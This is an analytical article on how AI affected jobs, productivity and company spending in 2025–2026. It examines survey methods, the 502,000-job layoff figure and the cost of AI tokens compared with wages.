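AI's reported effect on employment in 2025 was close to zero. For 2026, companies with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce their workforce by 0.7% on average, while smaller companies expected a slight increase. In a separate open-ended question, half of the executives wrote that AI would replace no roles or responsibilities, 44% described some replacement, and 6% were unsure.

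Larger changes are likely in the kinds of work people do. The executives expected the share of employees in routine clerical jobs, such as data entry and basic accounting, to fall by more than two percentage points by 2028, with most of the decline at large firms. They expected the share in skilled technical jobs, such as engineering and data analysis, to rise, mostly at small firms. Together, these shifts would barely change total employment, but a clerk at an insurance company can't simply become a data analyst at a start-up.

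To see which occupations were most exposed, the researchers divided the number of times executives described AI as replacing work in an occupation by the number of times they described it as enhancing that work. Office and administrative support scored about 2.0, meaning replacement was mentioned twice as often as enhancement. Business and financial occupations scored 0.8, computing 0.6 and management 0.1. The respondents were managers, which may have influenced the management score. Because the index counts mentions rather than jobs, a score of 2.0 doesn't mean that AI will destroy more office jobs than it improves.

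The survey also produced two different estimates of AI's effect on productivity. When asked directly, executives said that AI had raised output per worker by an average of 1.8% in 2025 and would raise it by 3.0% in 2026. Baslandze and colleagues compared this with an estimate based on the same executives' answers about revenue and employment. For example, if AI raises a company's revenue by 1.5% and reduces its staff by 0.3%, revenue per worker rises by about 1.8%. Calculated this way, the average gain was only 0.6% in 2025 and was expected to be 1.8% in 2026.

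The researchers call this a gap between perceived and measured productivity, but the "measured" figure also comes from executives' estimates, not company accounts. They think delay is the likely cause, because staff first have to learn to use AI and customers take time to pay for better products. The perceived gain for 2025 is about the same as the calculated gain for 2026, which fits a one-year delay. But the 2026 figure was still a forecast, and executives who overrate AI could also overestimate next year's revenue.

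The gap between perceived and calculated productivity gains matters for jobs because a company might cut staff because of gains it doesn't yet have. A company that cut its workforce by the perceived 1.8% in 2025, when the calculated gain was 0.6%, could be short of people. Productivity gains were reliably higher at companies that invested in AI to improve products or reach customers, but not at those that invested mainly to reduce labour costs. This agrees with Gartner's finding that companies with high returns from automation were no more likely than others to have cut staff.

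### Where the figure of 502,000 jobs comes from

Many people took a number from this survey as a forecast of layoffs. *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year* (Angelo, 2026), a Fortune article published on 24 March 2026, reported that finance chiefs expected AI to eliminate about 502,000 American jobs in 2026. The "9x" is that figure divided by the roughly 55,000 layoffs that employers attributed to AI in 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that counts announced job cuts.

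The researchers calculated the exact figure, 501,836, from the executives' answers. Each executive picked a range for the change in their own company's employment, and the researchers turned the ranges into numbers. For example, "decreased somewhat", meaning by 1 to 5%, became −3%, and "little to no change" became zero. They averaged the answers within four broad sectors, weighting them to match the mix of American firms and to give bigger employers more influence. Then they multiplied each average by the number of people working in that sector and added up the results.

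| Sector | Expected change in jobs, 2026 |
|---|---:|
| High-skill services | −271,290 |
| Finance | −111,243 |
| Low-skill services | −61,638 |
| Manufacturing and construction | −57,665 |
| Total | −501,836 |

The total has a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 262,000 to 741,000. For the last two sectors, the data are compatible with no change. Executives also chose from coarse ranges, so a company that expected to lose 1% of its staff counts as losing 3%, and one that expected to lose 0.5% probably counts as losing nobody.

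More importantly, 501,836 is a net change in headcount, which includes attrition and subtracts the jobs that growing firms expected to add. The Challenger figure counts only cuts that employers announced and attributed to AI. The ratio of the two is therefore not a reliable measure of how fast AI layoffs are growing. A fairer comparison would use the same executives' answers for both years, but they reported almost no effect in 2025, so any multiple would be huge and fairly meaningless.

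Fortune also wrote that 44% of finance chiefs planned AI-related job cuts. Those finance chiefs had described roles or responsibilities that AI would replace, and a company can take a responsibility away from someone without dismissing them. The article was otherwise more careful than its headline. Angelo called the expected loss, about 0.4% of 125 million jobs, a rounding error and quoted John Graham, one of the researchers, as saying it was "not the doomsday job scenario" of some headlines. Graham declined to rule out larger losses from 2028 on.

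Even if all 502,000 lost jobs were layoffs, they would average about 42,000 a month, far fewer than the 1.7 million layoffs in August 2025.

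## The Guggenheim findings and how much they can support

Guggenheim surveyed IT professionals, who see more of the technology than finance chiefs do, and less of the payroll. ZeroHedge's account of the survey gives these results:

| Question | Result |
|---|---:|
| Companies that had deployed AI agents | 81% |
| Companies that had deployed chatbots | 81% |
| Employees who use AI | 42% |
| Share of the workday for which they use it | about 22% |
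| Estimated productivity gain | 18% |
| AI's share of the IT budget | about 19% |
| Respondents expecting a separate budget line for AI | about half |
| Of those, respondents expecting to fund it partly with new money | 37% |
| Expected benefit to operating margin in 2027 | 3.1% |

The publicly accessible account gives no figure for layoffs, so readers can't tell whether a few respondents reported large cuts or none did. They can only draw conclusions about jobs indirectly, mainly from the productivity figure.

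### Agents, chatbots and the same 81%

The identical 81% figures for agents and chatbots may be a coincidence. In a sample of 150, 81% is 121 or 122 people, and a company that has one of these technologies will often have the other. But Guggenheim may have asked a single question that covered both, or someone may have copied one number onto two lines. If the 81% applies only to chatbots, the rate for agents is unknown.

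Second-hand accounts of broker research sometimes differ even on simple figures. When Guggenheim upgraded the software company ServiceNow in July 2026, The Daily Upside reported the bank's target price as $128 and Barchart reported it as $125.

Even if 81% is right for agents, it could describe very different companies. Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers of business software in May and June 2025, at organisations with at least 250 employees. It found that 75% were piloting, deploying or had deployed "some form of AI agents", but only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous ones, which need no human oversight. An agent that drafts a refund for a clerk to approve would count only towards the 75%, while one that pays the refund by itself would count towards both figures and might leave the clerk without work.

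"Deployed" is vague too. For its July 2026 survey, Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* counted an AI platform as deployed if it was "approved or in active use", so a company could qualify before anybody had used the platform much. An August poll reported in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) asked companies which agent platform they mainly relied on. Of 75 companies that had OpenAI's tools for building agents, 52 named them as their main platform. For Anthropic's tools, it was 17 of 45. Many companies evidently have an agent platform without building much on it.

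Baslandze and colleagues described AI adoption as widespread but shallow at most firms, consisting mostly of subscriptions. Adoption figures are also lower when the survey question is stricter. For example, McKinsey found that 40% of respondents from large organisations were scaling AI agents.

The 81% is also more than twice the Census Bureau's spring figure of 37% for firms with at least 250 employees, even though the bureau asked about AI of any kind. Guggenheim's companies may be much larger, and the bureau's question covered only two weeks. A few months of growth can't account for most of the gap. Gartner's 75% from a year earlier included pilots, so it can't be used as a baseline for measuring a surge.

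### Three meanings of an 18% productivity gain

If 42% of employees use AI for 22% of the day, as in the survey, then AI use takes up 42% × 22% = 9.2% of all working time. At the hypothetical company with 10,000 employees, 4,200 people would use AI for about an hour and three quarters of an eight-hour day.

What the 18% gain means for the company depends on whose work it describes:

- If people get 18% more done only while they are using AI, the company's output rises by 9.2% × 18%, or about 1.7%.
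- If AI users get 18% more done over the whole day, output rises by 42% × 18%, or about 7.6%.
- If the average employee gets 18% more done, including those who never use AI, output rises by 18%.

The higher readings require AI to be very effective in the time people spend with it. If an AI user spends 22% of the day with AI, that time has to produce what used to take 40% of the day for total output to rise by 18%. Each hour with AI then has to do the work of about 1.8 ordinary hours. For the whole company to gain 18%, the 9.2% of working time spent with AI has to produce what used to take 27.2%, so each hour with AI has to do the work of almost three. Some programmers may manage that, but it's hard to believe of the average employee. The calculation leaves out the output of agents that keep working while their user does something else, because those hours don't count as time spent with AI.

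Outside evidence favours the smallest reading, a gain of 1.7%. Baslandze and colleagues put the average gain for 2025 at 1.8% or 0.6%, depending on the method. According to ITPro, the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. A gain of 7.6% would be several times as large as these figures, and 18% about ten times. ITPro also noted that studies had found large gains in particular settings, such as customer support and writing, but that estimates for whole economies were much smaller. An 18% gain on the tasks where people use AI and a 1.7% gain for the company would fit that pattern.

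Guggenheim's figure for how many workers use AI is easier to believe than its figure for how long they use it. The 42% who use it is close to what American workers themselves report in the Real-Time Population Survey. But 22% of a 40-hour week is almost nine hours, and the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week. Executives spend much of their time in meetings, so their own use may be a poor guide to their staff's. An IT manager, however, may be thinking of programmers, who have an AI tool open most of the day.

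If the users in the calculation spent only 1.5 hours a week with AI, the smallest estimate would fall from 1.7% to about 0.3%. Yotzov and colleagues found the same average gain for the previous three years, but the match is partly luck, because the calculation uses an 18% figure from one survey and hours from another.

Multiplying averages also introduces an error. For example, if 70% of staff at one company use AI for 34% of the day, and 14% at another use it for 10%, the averages are Guggenheim's 42% and 22%. Multiplying those gives 9.2%, but staff spend 23.8% of their time using AI at the first company and 1.4% at the second, which averages 12.6%. If companies with more users also have heavier users, as seems likely, the true figure is higher than the product of the averages, but calculating the difference would require the individual answers.

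All of this assumes the 18% is accurate, but it is an estimate by people who may have chosen or installed the technology. Few companies measure the output of office workers well enough to check such a number. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) reported that management's optimism about AI had no measurable link to productivity. Respondents who say 18% may well be right that their colleagues find AI useful and still have little idea how much more the company produces.

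### From output to margins and jobs

Operating profit is the revenue left after the costs of running the business, and operating margin is that profit as a percentage of revenue. Operating margin differs from output per worker, but the two are connected. Suppose the hypothetical company has revenue of $2.5 billion. Its 10,000 employees each cost $100,000 a year, so its payroll is $1 billion. If its other costs are $1.25 billion, its operating profit is $250 million, a margin of 10%.

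If AI lets staff produce more, the company could keep its output the same with fewer people. The table shows the results for each interpretation of the 18%, excluding the cost of the AI.

| What the 18% applies to | Gain in output per worker | Jobs no longer needed | Rise in operating margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Time spent using AI | 1.7% | 164 | 0.7 points |
| All the work of AI users | 7.6% | 703 | 2.8 points |
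| All the work of all employees | 18% | 1,525 | 6.1 points |

Attrition of about 800 people a year could remove 703 jobs within a year, and 1,525 in slightly less than two, without any layoffs.

The company could also keep everyone and sell more. If it raises output by 7.6% and finds buyers at the old prices, revenue grows to about $2.69 billion. Its other costs grow in proportion, payroll stays at $1 billion, and profit comes to nearly $345 million. The margin is 12.8%, the same as if it had cut 703 jobs. A forecast of higher margins is therefore not evidence for or against job losses unless the respondent also explains where the extra profit will come from. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected some of each, with productivity up 1.4%, output up 0.8% and jobs down 0.7%.

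A third possibility is that the time employees save doesn't raise profit. They may use it to check their work more carefully, answer more emails or go home earlier. Some of this is valuable, but revenue and payroll don't change and the company still has to pay for the AI, so its margin falls.

The respondents forecast a benefit of 3.1% for 2027, but it isn't clear whether they meant percentage points. If they did, the hypothetical company's margin would rise from 10% to 13.1%, slightly more than in the middle row of the table. Under the smallest reading of the productivity gain, labour savings couldn't produce that rise at any profitable company, because payroll would have to be almost 1.9 times revenue. The respondents would have to expect most of the benefit to come from something else, such as better products or higher prices. If they instead meant that profit per dollar of revenue would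 be 3.1% higher than otherwise, the margin would rise only to 10.31%. Labour savings from even the smallest productivity gain could produce that rise and leave some money for the AI bill.

Respondents also disagreed more than the average suggests. More of them expected a mid-to-high single-digit decrease in margin for 2027 than for 2026. As an invented example, if eight people expect a rise of 5.5 points and two expect a fall of 6.5, their average forecast is a rise of 3.1 points, though none of them expects a figure close to that. The pessimists could be thinking of rising AI bills, or of competitors who use the same technology to undercut their prices. An IT professional probably knows more about the bills than about the prices, and a finance chief would be a better person to ask about margins.

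### AI's share of the IT budget

Guggenheim's figure of 19% for AI's share of IT budgets conflicts with a similar survey by Goldman Sachs. Newswav's *Enterprise IT spending sentiment weakens as firms reassess budgets amid AI shift* reports that 88% of the chief information officers Goldman surveyed expected AI to take less than 10% of their IT budget over the next 12 months. The survey also found that 42% expected generative AI's share to pass 10% within three years.

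The two banks can't both be right about the same companies and the same kind of spending. Even if all of Goldman's 88% spent the full 10%, the remaining 12% would have to devote about 85% of their IT budgets to AI to bring the average up to 19%. Most likely, the banks, or the people answering, counted different things. One company might count only what it pays AI vendors, while another might also count the AI features bundled into its ordinary software, the computers that run its models and the salaries of the staff who look after them.

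Many respondents were probably guessing as well. According to KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026), only 26% of organisations could see in real time what it cost them to run AI at scale. Billing by the token makes the total harder to predict than a fixed price per user.

The banks agree more closely on where the money for AI comes from. Goldman found that companies paid for AI largely by moving money from other parts of the budget. In the Guggenheim survey, about 75 of the 150 respondents expected a separate budget line for AI, and 37% of those expected some of that money to be new. That is around 28 people, or less than a fifth of all respondents, although the other half may not have had a separate budget to describe.

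### Sampling error in a survey of 150

If Guggenheim had drawn its 150 respondents at random from all large companies, the usual 95% margin of error for a share p among n respondents would be 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 81% of 150 people, this is about 6 percentage points, giving a range of 75% to 87%. For 37% of roughly 75 people, it is about 11 points, giving a range of 26% to 48%. The first result would safely show that most large companies had deployed whatever the question covered. The second would show only that a minority of those expecting a separate budget planned to use new money, and it would barely show that, since the range reaches 48%.

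The same formula can't give a margin of error for the 22%, the 18% or the 3.1%, because these are averages of people's estimates. Their uncertainty depends on how widely the estimates differed, which is unpublished. The 18% average for productivity gain is fairly precise if most respondents gave figures near it, but less precise if half said 5% and half said 31%.

A sample of 150 companies is least useful for measuring rare events, and mass layoffs caused by AI might be rare but large. If 2% of large companies had carried one out, the chance that a random sample of 150 would include none of them is 0.98^150, or about 5%. So even if every respondent had answered "none", the survey could not comfortably rule out a rate of 2%. Among 1,000 large companies, that rate would mean 20 mass layoffs, and if each eliminated 5,000 jobs, 100,000 people would be out of work.

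### How the respondents were chosen

The way Guggenheim chose its respondents is probably a bigger problem than sampling error. Estimates of sampling error assume a random sample, and the published account doesn't explain how Guggenheim found the people it surveyed. They might be clients, members of a paid online panel or people the bank's analysts already knew. Paid panels attract impostors, and an analyst's contacts may be more interested in new technology than most of their peers.

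Other survey reports give more detail about their methods. Wharton Human-AI Research and GBK Collective's *Accountable Acceleration* (2025) gives its fieldwork dates, 26 June to 11 July 2025, and describes a 15-minute online survey that repeats studies from 2023 and 2024. The consulting firm Altman Solon's *2025 Cloud and Generative AI Survey* (2025), a study of 501 buyers of IT and cloud services, lists the conditions people had to meet to take part, including involvement in adopting generative AI.

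A screening rule like that makes sense for a study of what buyers want, but it can raise the measured adoption rate a good deal. In a hypothetical group of 200 large companies, 120 have deployed agents. All 120 have someone involved in AI adoption, but only 28 of the other 80 do. A survey that accepts only such people can reach 148 companies, and 120 of those, or 81%, have deployed agents, although the true rate is 60%. It is unknown whether Guggenheim had such a rule. If it did, a larger sample would have made the estimate more precise but would not have removed this bias.

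### What IT professionals know about jobs

IT staff can answer some of these questions well because they buy the software, connect it to the company's data, and deal with complaints when it fails. An IT manager is much more likely than a personnel manager to know whether an agent is in daily use or stuck in a trial.

Even so, many companies know little about their own AI use. In Larridin's *State of Enterprise AI Q1 2026* (2026), 45.6% of organisations did not know what share of their workforce had adopted AI. Larridin is a vendor in this market and has a reason to make poor oversight look common, but the problem is plausible. Employees use personal accounts that the IT department never sees, and an approved tool may go unused for months. A respondent asked to estimate how many colleagues use AI, and for how much of the day, may be guessing both.

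IT departments have some knowledge of layoffs because they open and close employees' accounts and pay for software licences by the user. They would notice if several thousand people left, but they are less likely to notice that the legal department has stopped hiring trainees, and they may not know why a job disappeared. At a multinational company, a respondent in one country may not hear about a restructuring in another.

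IT decision-makers also differ from other managers in their views on hiring. Hale (2026), in *Some businesses expect to hire more workers thanks to AI*, reported that two in three IT decision-makers thought AI would boost hiring, whereas almost every executive in Mercer's survey expected AI to cause at least some reduction in headcount. IT decision-makers may be thinking of their own departments, which need people to install and supervise the new systems. If a company hired 50 AI engineers and left 500 clerical vacancies unfilled, its IT manager could reasonably report growth.

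The wording of a question about jobs can matter as much as who answers it. *AI Isn't Replacing Humans, but It Is Changing Our Jobs a Lot* (Elsner, Goering and Witte, 2026) describes an investor's survey of 100 technology leaders in which 73% reported that AI was adding to existing teams without reducing headcount, or was having no measurable effect on hiring. It puts "any outright reduction" at 18%, but most of that was the 14% who said AI was slowing hiring in some departments. Those people would presumably have answered no to a question only about layoffs. Without Guggenheim's wording and answer options, it's impossible to tell how its survey would have counted them.

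### Guggenheim and the fall in software shares

Guggenheim published its survey while investors were arguing about whether AI would ruin the companies that sell business software. By early February 2026, Fortune was blaming Anthropic's Claude for a "trillion-dollar selloff". The fear was that customers would use AI to write their own programs instead of buying them, and that AI agents would do employees' work, so companies would pay for fewer users. Traders called the prospect the "SaaSpocalypse", after SaaS, or software as a service, which customers rent over the internet.

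By the start of July, an exchange-traded fund of American software shares had fallen 12.4% for the year, while the Nasdaq Composite index, which includes many technology companies, had risen 12.2%. StockStory's *Guidewire Software, Veeva Systems, and Paycom Shares Are Soaring* (2026) reports that Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, was down about 43% for the year in late June. Accenture, a consulting company that installs such software, lost almost 20% in a single day after it cut its growth forecast and blamed AI for weaker demand.

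The fall was uneven. According to Evercore ISI figures cited by Morningstar, makers of application software (the programs that office staff use directly) had lost 40% over a year, while makers of infrastructure software (which runs and protects other programs) had gained 51%. This is roughly what one would expect if investors thought AI would reduce the number of people using software but not the amount of computing.

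On 1 July, John DiFucci of Guggenheim upgraded Salesforce, ServiceNow and Check Point, a maker of security software. Their shares rose by between 2.9% and 6.6% that day. DiFucci called the most pessimistic view of the industry "a hallucination" and argued that companies keep using software once they depend on it to run their business. DiFucci wrote that share prices implied many software companies would shrink for ever. Within a year, ServiceNow's share price had fallen from 62.1 to 23.7 times its expected yearly earnings, according to The Daily Upside.

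StockStory reported that DiFucci called the risks from AI to these companies "very real", did not see ServiceNow as a beneficiary of AI, and thought it unlikely to make much money from AI soon. DiFucci nevertheless thought the shares had become cheap enough to buy. According to Barchart, DiFucci had rated ServiceNow "sell" until December 2025, after which the shares fell about another 35%.

DiFucci's team may not have run the survey. Guggenheim has had other analysts in neighbouring industries, such as Jonathan Lee, who began its coverage of Accenture and ten other IT services companies, according to Moomoo. Accenture's customers are also large companies with IT departments, so either team could have used a survey of 150 employees at such companies.

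### Which way an interest could bend the result

Guggenheim had just told clients to buy Salesforce, so it had an interest in finding that Salesforce's customers were keeping their staff and that mass layoffs had not come. The findings on adoption fit that interest less well. If AI takes 19% of IT budgets and most of the money comes from elsewhere in the budget, some of it could come from spending on ordinary software. A lower figure would have made a better case for software shares.

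Bias of this kind can arise even when every answer is real. An analyst can ask about layoffs but not unfilled vacancies, or put a cheerful result in the title and a fall in margins on page 14. There is no evidence that Guggenheim did any of this. ZeroHedge then chose which findings to present to a general audience, and a headline about AI use surging without layoffs attracts more readers than one about budget lines.

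Analysts also have reasons to be accurate. Their clients are professional investors who can compare a forecast with company results a few months later, and an analyst who is regularly wrong loses their attention. Banks' surveys don't always support the shares their analysts cover, either. People Matters reported that Morgan Stanley downgraded Accenture after the bank's survey of chief information officers pointed to only 2% growth in IT services spending. Guggenheim's survey also includes awkward results, such as the growing number of respondents who expected AI to hurt margins.

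The better reason to take the claim about layoffs seriously is that it agrees with the Census Bureau's supplement and the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, whose organisers do not recommend shares. Guggenheim's 150 answers are of unknown origin, but it is much easier to accept an absence of mass layoffs on that evidence than it would have been to accept the more surprising result that large companies were making them. The survey adds very little to the Census supplement, which had 117,000 respondents, except a later date. The supplement closed in February 2026, before most of the year's growth in the use of agents.

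## What companies pay for AI and whether it competes with wages

Agents have made AI much more expensive to use. In spring 2026 some companies spent their annual AI budgets within months, and executives began comparing the cost of AI with the cost of staff. If AI costs more than the people it replaces, a company can't save money by dismissing them.

### How billing by the token works

A flat monthly fee per user works well for chatbots because people can only type so many questions. Agents can run for hours on their own, so vendors have started to charge for use instead. Angelo (2026) reports in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* that Anthropic moved away from its flat fee. Its plan for large companies now combines a fee per user with a charge for tokens used.

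Vendors charge separately for the text a model reads (input tokens) and the text it writes (output tokens), and output costs more. They discount cached input, which is text the model processed earlier in the same job. On OpenAI's rate card for large customers, a million tokens on the model GPT-6 Sol cost $2 for new input, $0.20 for cached input and $10 for output. At those prices, a chatbot question with 500 tokens of new input and 500 of output costs 0.6 cents.

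An agent costs more mainly because it rereads the whole history of the job at every step. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code and takes 40 steps. At each step it writes 500 tokens and gets back 1,500 tokens of test results or file contents, so at the last step it reads 98,000 tokens.

| Type of token | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New input | 98,000 | $2.00 | $0.20 |
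| Cached input | 2,262,000 | $0.20 | $0.45 |
| Output | 20,000 | $10.00 | $0.20 |
| Total | 2,380,000 | | $0.85 |

The job uses 2,380 times as many tokens as the chatbot question and costs about 140 times as much. Doubling the number of steps would make the job cost 2.7 times as much, because the model has to reprocess a longer history at each later step.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 500 real programming problems, using eight models that newer ones have since overtaken. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical chat about code. Costs were hard to predict. When an agent tackled the same problem four times, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and beyond a moderate level extra spending didn't improve the results. The agents guessed too low when asked to estimate their token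 use in advance, and a manager setting next year's budget has the added difficulty of not knowing what the jobs will be.

### Cheaper tokens and bigger bills

Token prices have fallen even for the best models. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, down from $10 for the previous version. According to the consulting firm Bain, the cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025, but the number used grew 4.5 times. Together, these changes make the total bill 2.25 times as large.

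Bain says spending is rising because companies switch to the newest model instead of saving money by keeping the old one, agents take on longer jobs, and a team with one use for agents soon finds ten more. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, called this "Jevons paradox in action", according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*. Amodei had applied the same paradox to lawyers.

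AI spending per programmer has grown too. A version of Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* from about mid-2025 put the average cost of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, at $50–60 per developer per month. Anthropic later raised that figure to $150–250.

High AI bills can fall, however. According to Bain, AT&T reported cutting its AI costs by 90% after it began sending simple tasks to small, specialised models.

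### Tokenmaxxing and Uber's cap

Some employers increased their AI bills by rewarding token use. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that gave heavy users titles such as "Token Legend". Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reported that employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that some kept agents working for hours to increase their totals. The top user averaged 281 billion tokens, which Munis estimated could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million. That estimate is based on the price of new input for every token. If nearly all the tokens were cached and billed at a 90% discount, like OpenAI's, the cost would be closer to $140,000.

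Amazon employees ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a similar leaderboard, Fortune (2026) reported. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". Rogelberg (2026) wrote in *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* that Meta and Amazon scrapped the tracking after employees gave AI useless tasks. At Meta, though, the stated reason on the closed leaderboard was a leak of its data, and the company said it had not asked the employee to take the leaderboard down.

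Uber also ranked its engineers by AI use, and it spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in about four months, about three times as fast as planned. The budget may have been small, so this doesn't show that Uber spent a lot. Andrew Macdonald, Uber's chief operating officer, said in May that it was hard to connect the increased use of Claude Code with useful new features for customers.

Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month for each AI coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). Someone who uses two tools can therefore spend $3,000 a month, although some later articles described the cap as $1,500 per employee in total. The cap applies only to coding agents.

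By August Uber had its AI costs under control. Its technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, wrote that the number of employees using the most advanced AI tools had quadrupled while the cost per token had fallen (Rogelberg, 2026, *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*). Uber had made better use of caching, changed its default model settings and shown engineers what they were spending. Its finance chief told investors that total AI spending was "broadly stable", according to Constellation Research's *Uber controls token spend, outlines AI use cases*.

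Meta and Uber may not be typical. Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026), in *Was Widespread TokenMaxxing Ever Really Here?*, drew on conversations with more than 50 customers and judged the reports about the two companies overstated. They blamed poor incentives that they had not found at other companies. They also found that AI budgets had become normal, ranging from $250 to tens of thousands of dollars a month.

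### How worried executives were

The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) surveyed 534 American decision-makers at the level of senior vice-president or above between 24 April and 17 May, and published the results on 28 July. Among those whose organisations were investing in AI, 82% said their organisation was concerned about token use and its cost. Of those also using tools that require tokens, 98% said costs had made their organisation reconsider its approach.

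In the same group, more people said their organisation was reconsidering the scope of its AI rollout by expanding it (37%) than by reducing it (15%). More also said it was speeding up the rollout (29%) than slowing it down (15%). In answer to a narrower question in a McKinsey survey at about the same time, one in five participants said their organisation had actively constrained AI use because of operating costs, according to MarketScale.

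A year earlier, 35% of executives had predicted that their organisation would be spending at least $10 million on AI by now, but only 23% reported doing so. Nearly all (98%) reported a positive return on AI, although 89% of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues a few months earlier had seen no effect on productivity. Either a great deal changed by May, or EY's questions encouraged positive answers. EY sells advice on AI, so it benefits if executives worry about costs but still believe AI is worth the money.

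### What an average firm spends

Firms expected to spend an average of $2,068 per employee on AI in 2026, up from $1,358 in 2025, according to the Atlanta Fed study *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The researchers surveyed senior executives in March and published the results in May. The averages are employment-weighted and include hardware, training and IT support as well as software. At the 2026 average, spending across all private-sector employees outside farming would total about $280 billion.

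A few heavy spenders pull the average up. More than half of firms expected to spend no more than $200 per employee in 2026, while the top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800. The average would have been $3,108 if Barrero and colleagues had not limited the influence of the most extreme 1% of answers. Firms in professional and business services expected to spend $3,470 per employee, and manufacturers nearly $900.

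Payment records show a similar gap. Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) analyzed transactions from more than 70,000 businesses that use Ramp's corporate cards and bill payment. The median AI adopter spent $11.95 per employee a month, or about $143 a year, while the top 1% spent more than $7,400 a month. Ramp's figures include rented computing power, according to TechInformed, so some of the biggest spenders may be building AI products to sell.

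Barrero and colleagues also asked how AI would affect hiring over the next 12 months. Firms expected it to reduce hiring by 0.8% for workers with college degrees and 1.1% for those without. The hypothetical company that hires 800 people a year would hire six to nine fewer.

For the longer term, Barrero and colleagues cite the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, in which American executives expected AI to raise productivity by 2.25% and cut headcount by 1.2% over three years.

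### When tokens pay for themselves

In an invented example, a worker costs a company $150,000 a year, including benefits. If the worker uses $500 of tokens a month, that adds $6,000 a year, or 4%, so the worker has to produce 4% more output of equal value for the company to break even. At $5,000 a month, the tokens cost $60,000 a year and the worker has to produce 40% more.

| Tokens per month | Tokens per year | Extra output needed to break even |
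|---:|---:|---:|
| $200 | $2,400 | 1.6% |
| $500 | $6,000 | 4% |
| $1,500 | $18,000 | 12% |
| $5,000 | $60,000 | 40% |

The first row is a typical Claude Code bill, and the third is Uber's cap for one tool. At typical bills, even a modest benefit covers the cost, provided the extra output is worth as much as the rest of the worker's output. Macdonald's difficulty at Uber was that engineers might have been shipping more without giving customers more of what they wanted.

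Very high spending on AI can also pay off. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of the engineer's salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive. Doubling the engineer's output would have been enough to break even. But this example involves one exceptional engineer, and the productivity figure is Bosworth's estimate.

Whether layoffs save money depends on token spending as well as productivity. A hundred of these workers cost $15 million a year. If each uses $5,000 of tokens a month and produces 40% more, about 71 of them can do the work of the original hundred, but with tokens they would still cost about $15 million, so dismissing the other 29 would save almost nothing. If the same 40% gain took only $500 of tokens a month per worker, the company would save about $3.9 million a year.

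By the Atlanta Fed's averages, AI spending comes close to breaking even. At $2,068 per employee, the hypothetical company with 10,000 employees and a $1 billion payroll would spend $20.7 million a year. Cutting headcount by 1.2% would save $12 million, which wouldn't cover the AI spending on its own. A productivity gain of 2.25% would be worth about $22.5 million, just enough to cover it, but executives expected that gain to take three years.

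### Evidence for two opposite effects on jobs

High AI bills could protect jobs by making it uneconomical to replace workers with AI, or threaten jobs by forcing companies to cut payroll to cover the bills. Some evidence supports each possibility.

Bain reports that agents already cost more than offshore staff for some kinds of work, though it calls such cases sparse. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice-president at Nvidia, said that the cost of computing for his team was "far beyond" the cost of its employees. But his team does research on deep learning, which needs a lot of computing whether or not it replaces anyone, so his remark is little evidence about costs in an insurance company's claims department. Macdonald said that Uber would have to weigh token costs "versus headcount" and that the trade-off became harder to justify without a clear link to useful features. None of these is a documented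 case of a company keeping workers because tokens were too expensive.

There is more direct evidence that AI spending reduces spending on staff, some of it also from Uber. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said the company was making up for AI costs by hiring fewer people, according to heise's *Uber finds AI investments increasingly difficult to justify*. Uber later cut headcount by about 10–20% in a few parts of the company, including 10% of its customer service workforce, CX Dive (2026) reported. Khosrowshahi also expected productivity gains from AI to slow hiring, so it isn't clear how much of the slowdown came from AI costs and how much from needing fewer people.

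Andy Challenger, whose firm counts announced job cuts, said companies were moving budgets to AI "at the expense of jobs", according to Search Engine Journal (2026). He later argued that money for jobs was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the jobs themselves, CBS News reported. His firm relies on what employers announce, so the effect may be exaggerated by AI-washing, in which employers blame AI for cuts they made for other reasons.

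Fortune (2026) quoted a similar view of the biggest spenders, that "job cuts are funding AI expenditures". It pointed to Amazon, which announced 30,000 job cuts while planning about $200 billion of capital spending for 2026. The cuts can't have funded much of that spending, because even if each job cost $200,000 a year, they would save only $6 billion, or 3% of the total. Amazon also rents out much of its computing power, so its capital spending is different from the token bill of a company that only uses AI.

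Ramp's data seem to contradict the idea that spending on AI leaves less money for wages. Companies that invested heavily in AI increased their headcount by 10.2% in the two years after adopting it, and their entry-level jobs by 12%. However, fast-growing companies have more money for AI and would have hired more people anyway. Ramp's customers may also differ from the large companies in the Guggenheim survey.

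At most firms, AI spending is still too small for either effect to matter much. At $200 per employee, the hypothetical company would pay $2 million a year, the cost of 20 of its 10,000 jobs. Even at $2,800 per employee, the threshold for the top tenth of firms, it would pay $28 million, the cost of 280 jobs. It could cover that without layoffs by not replacing about a third of the people who quit or retire each year.

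## What other surveys of companies found in summer 2026

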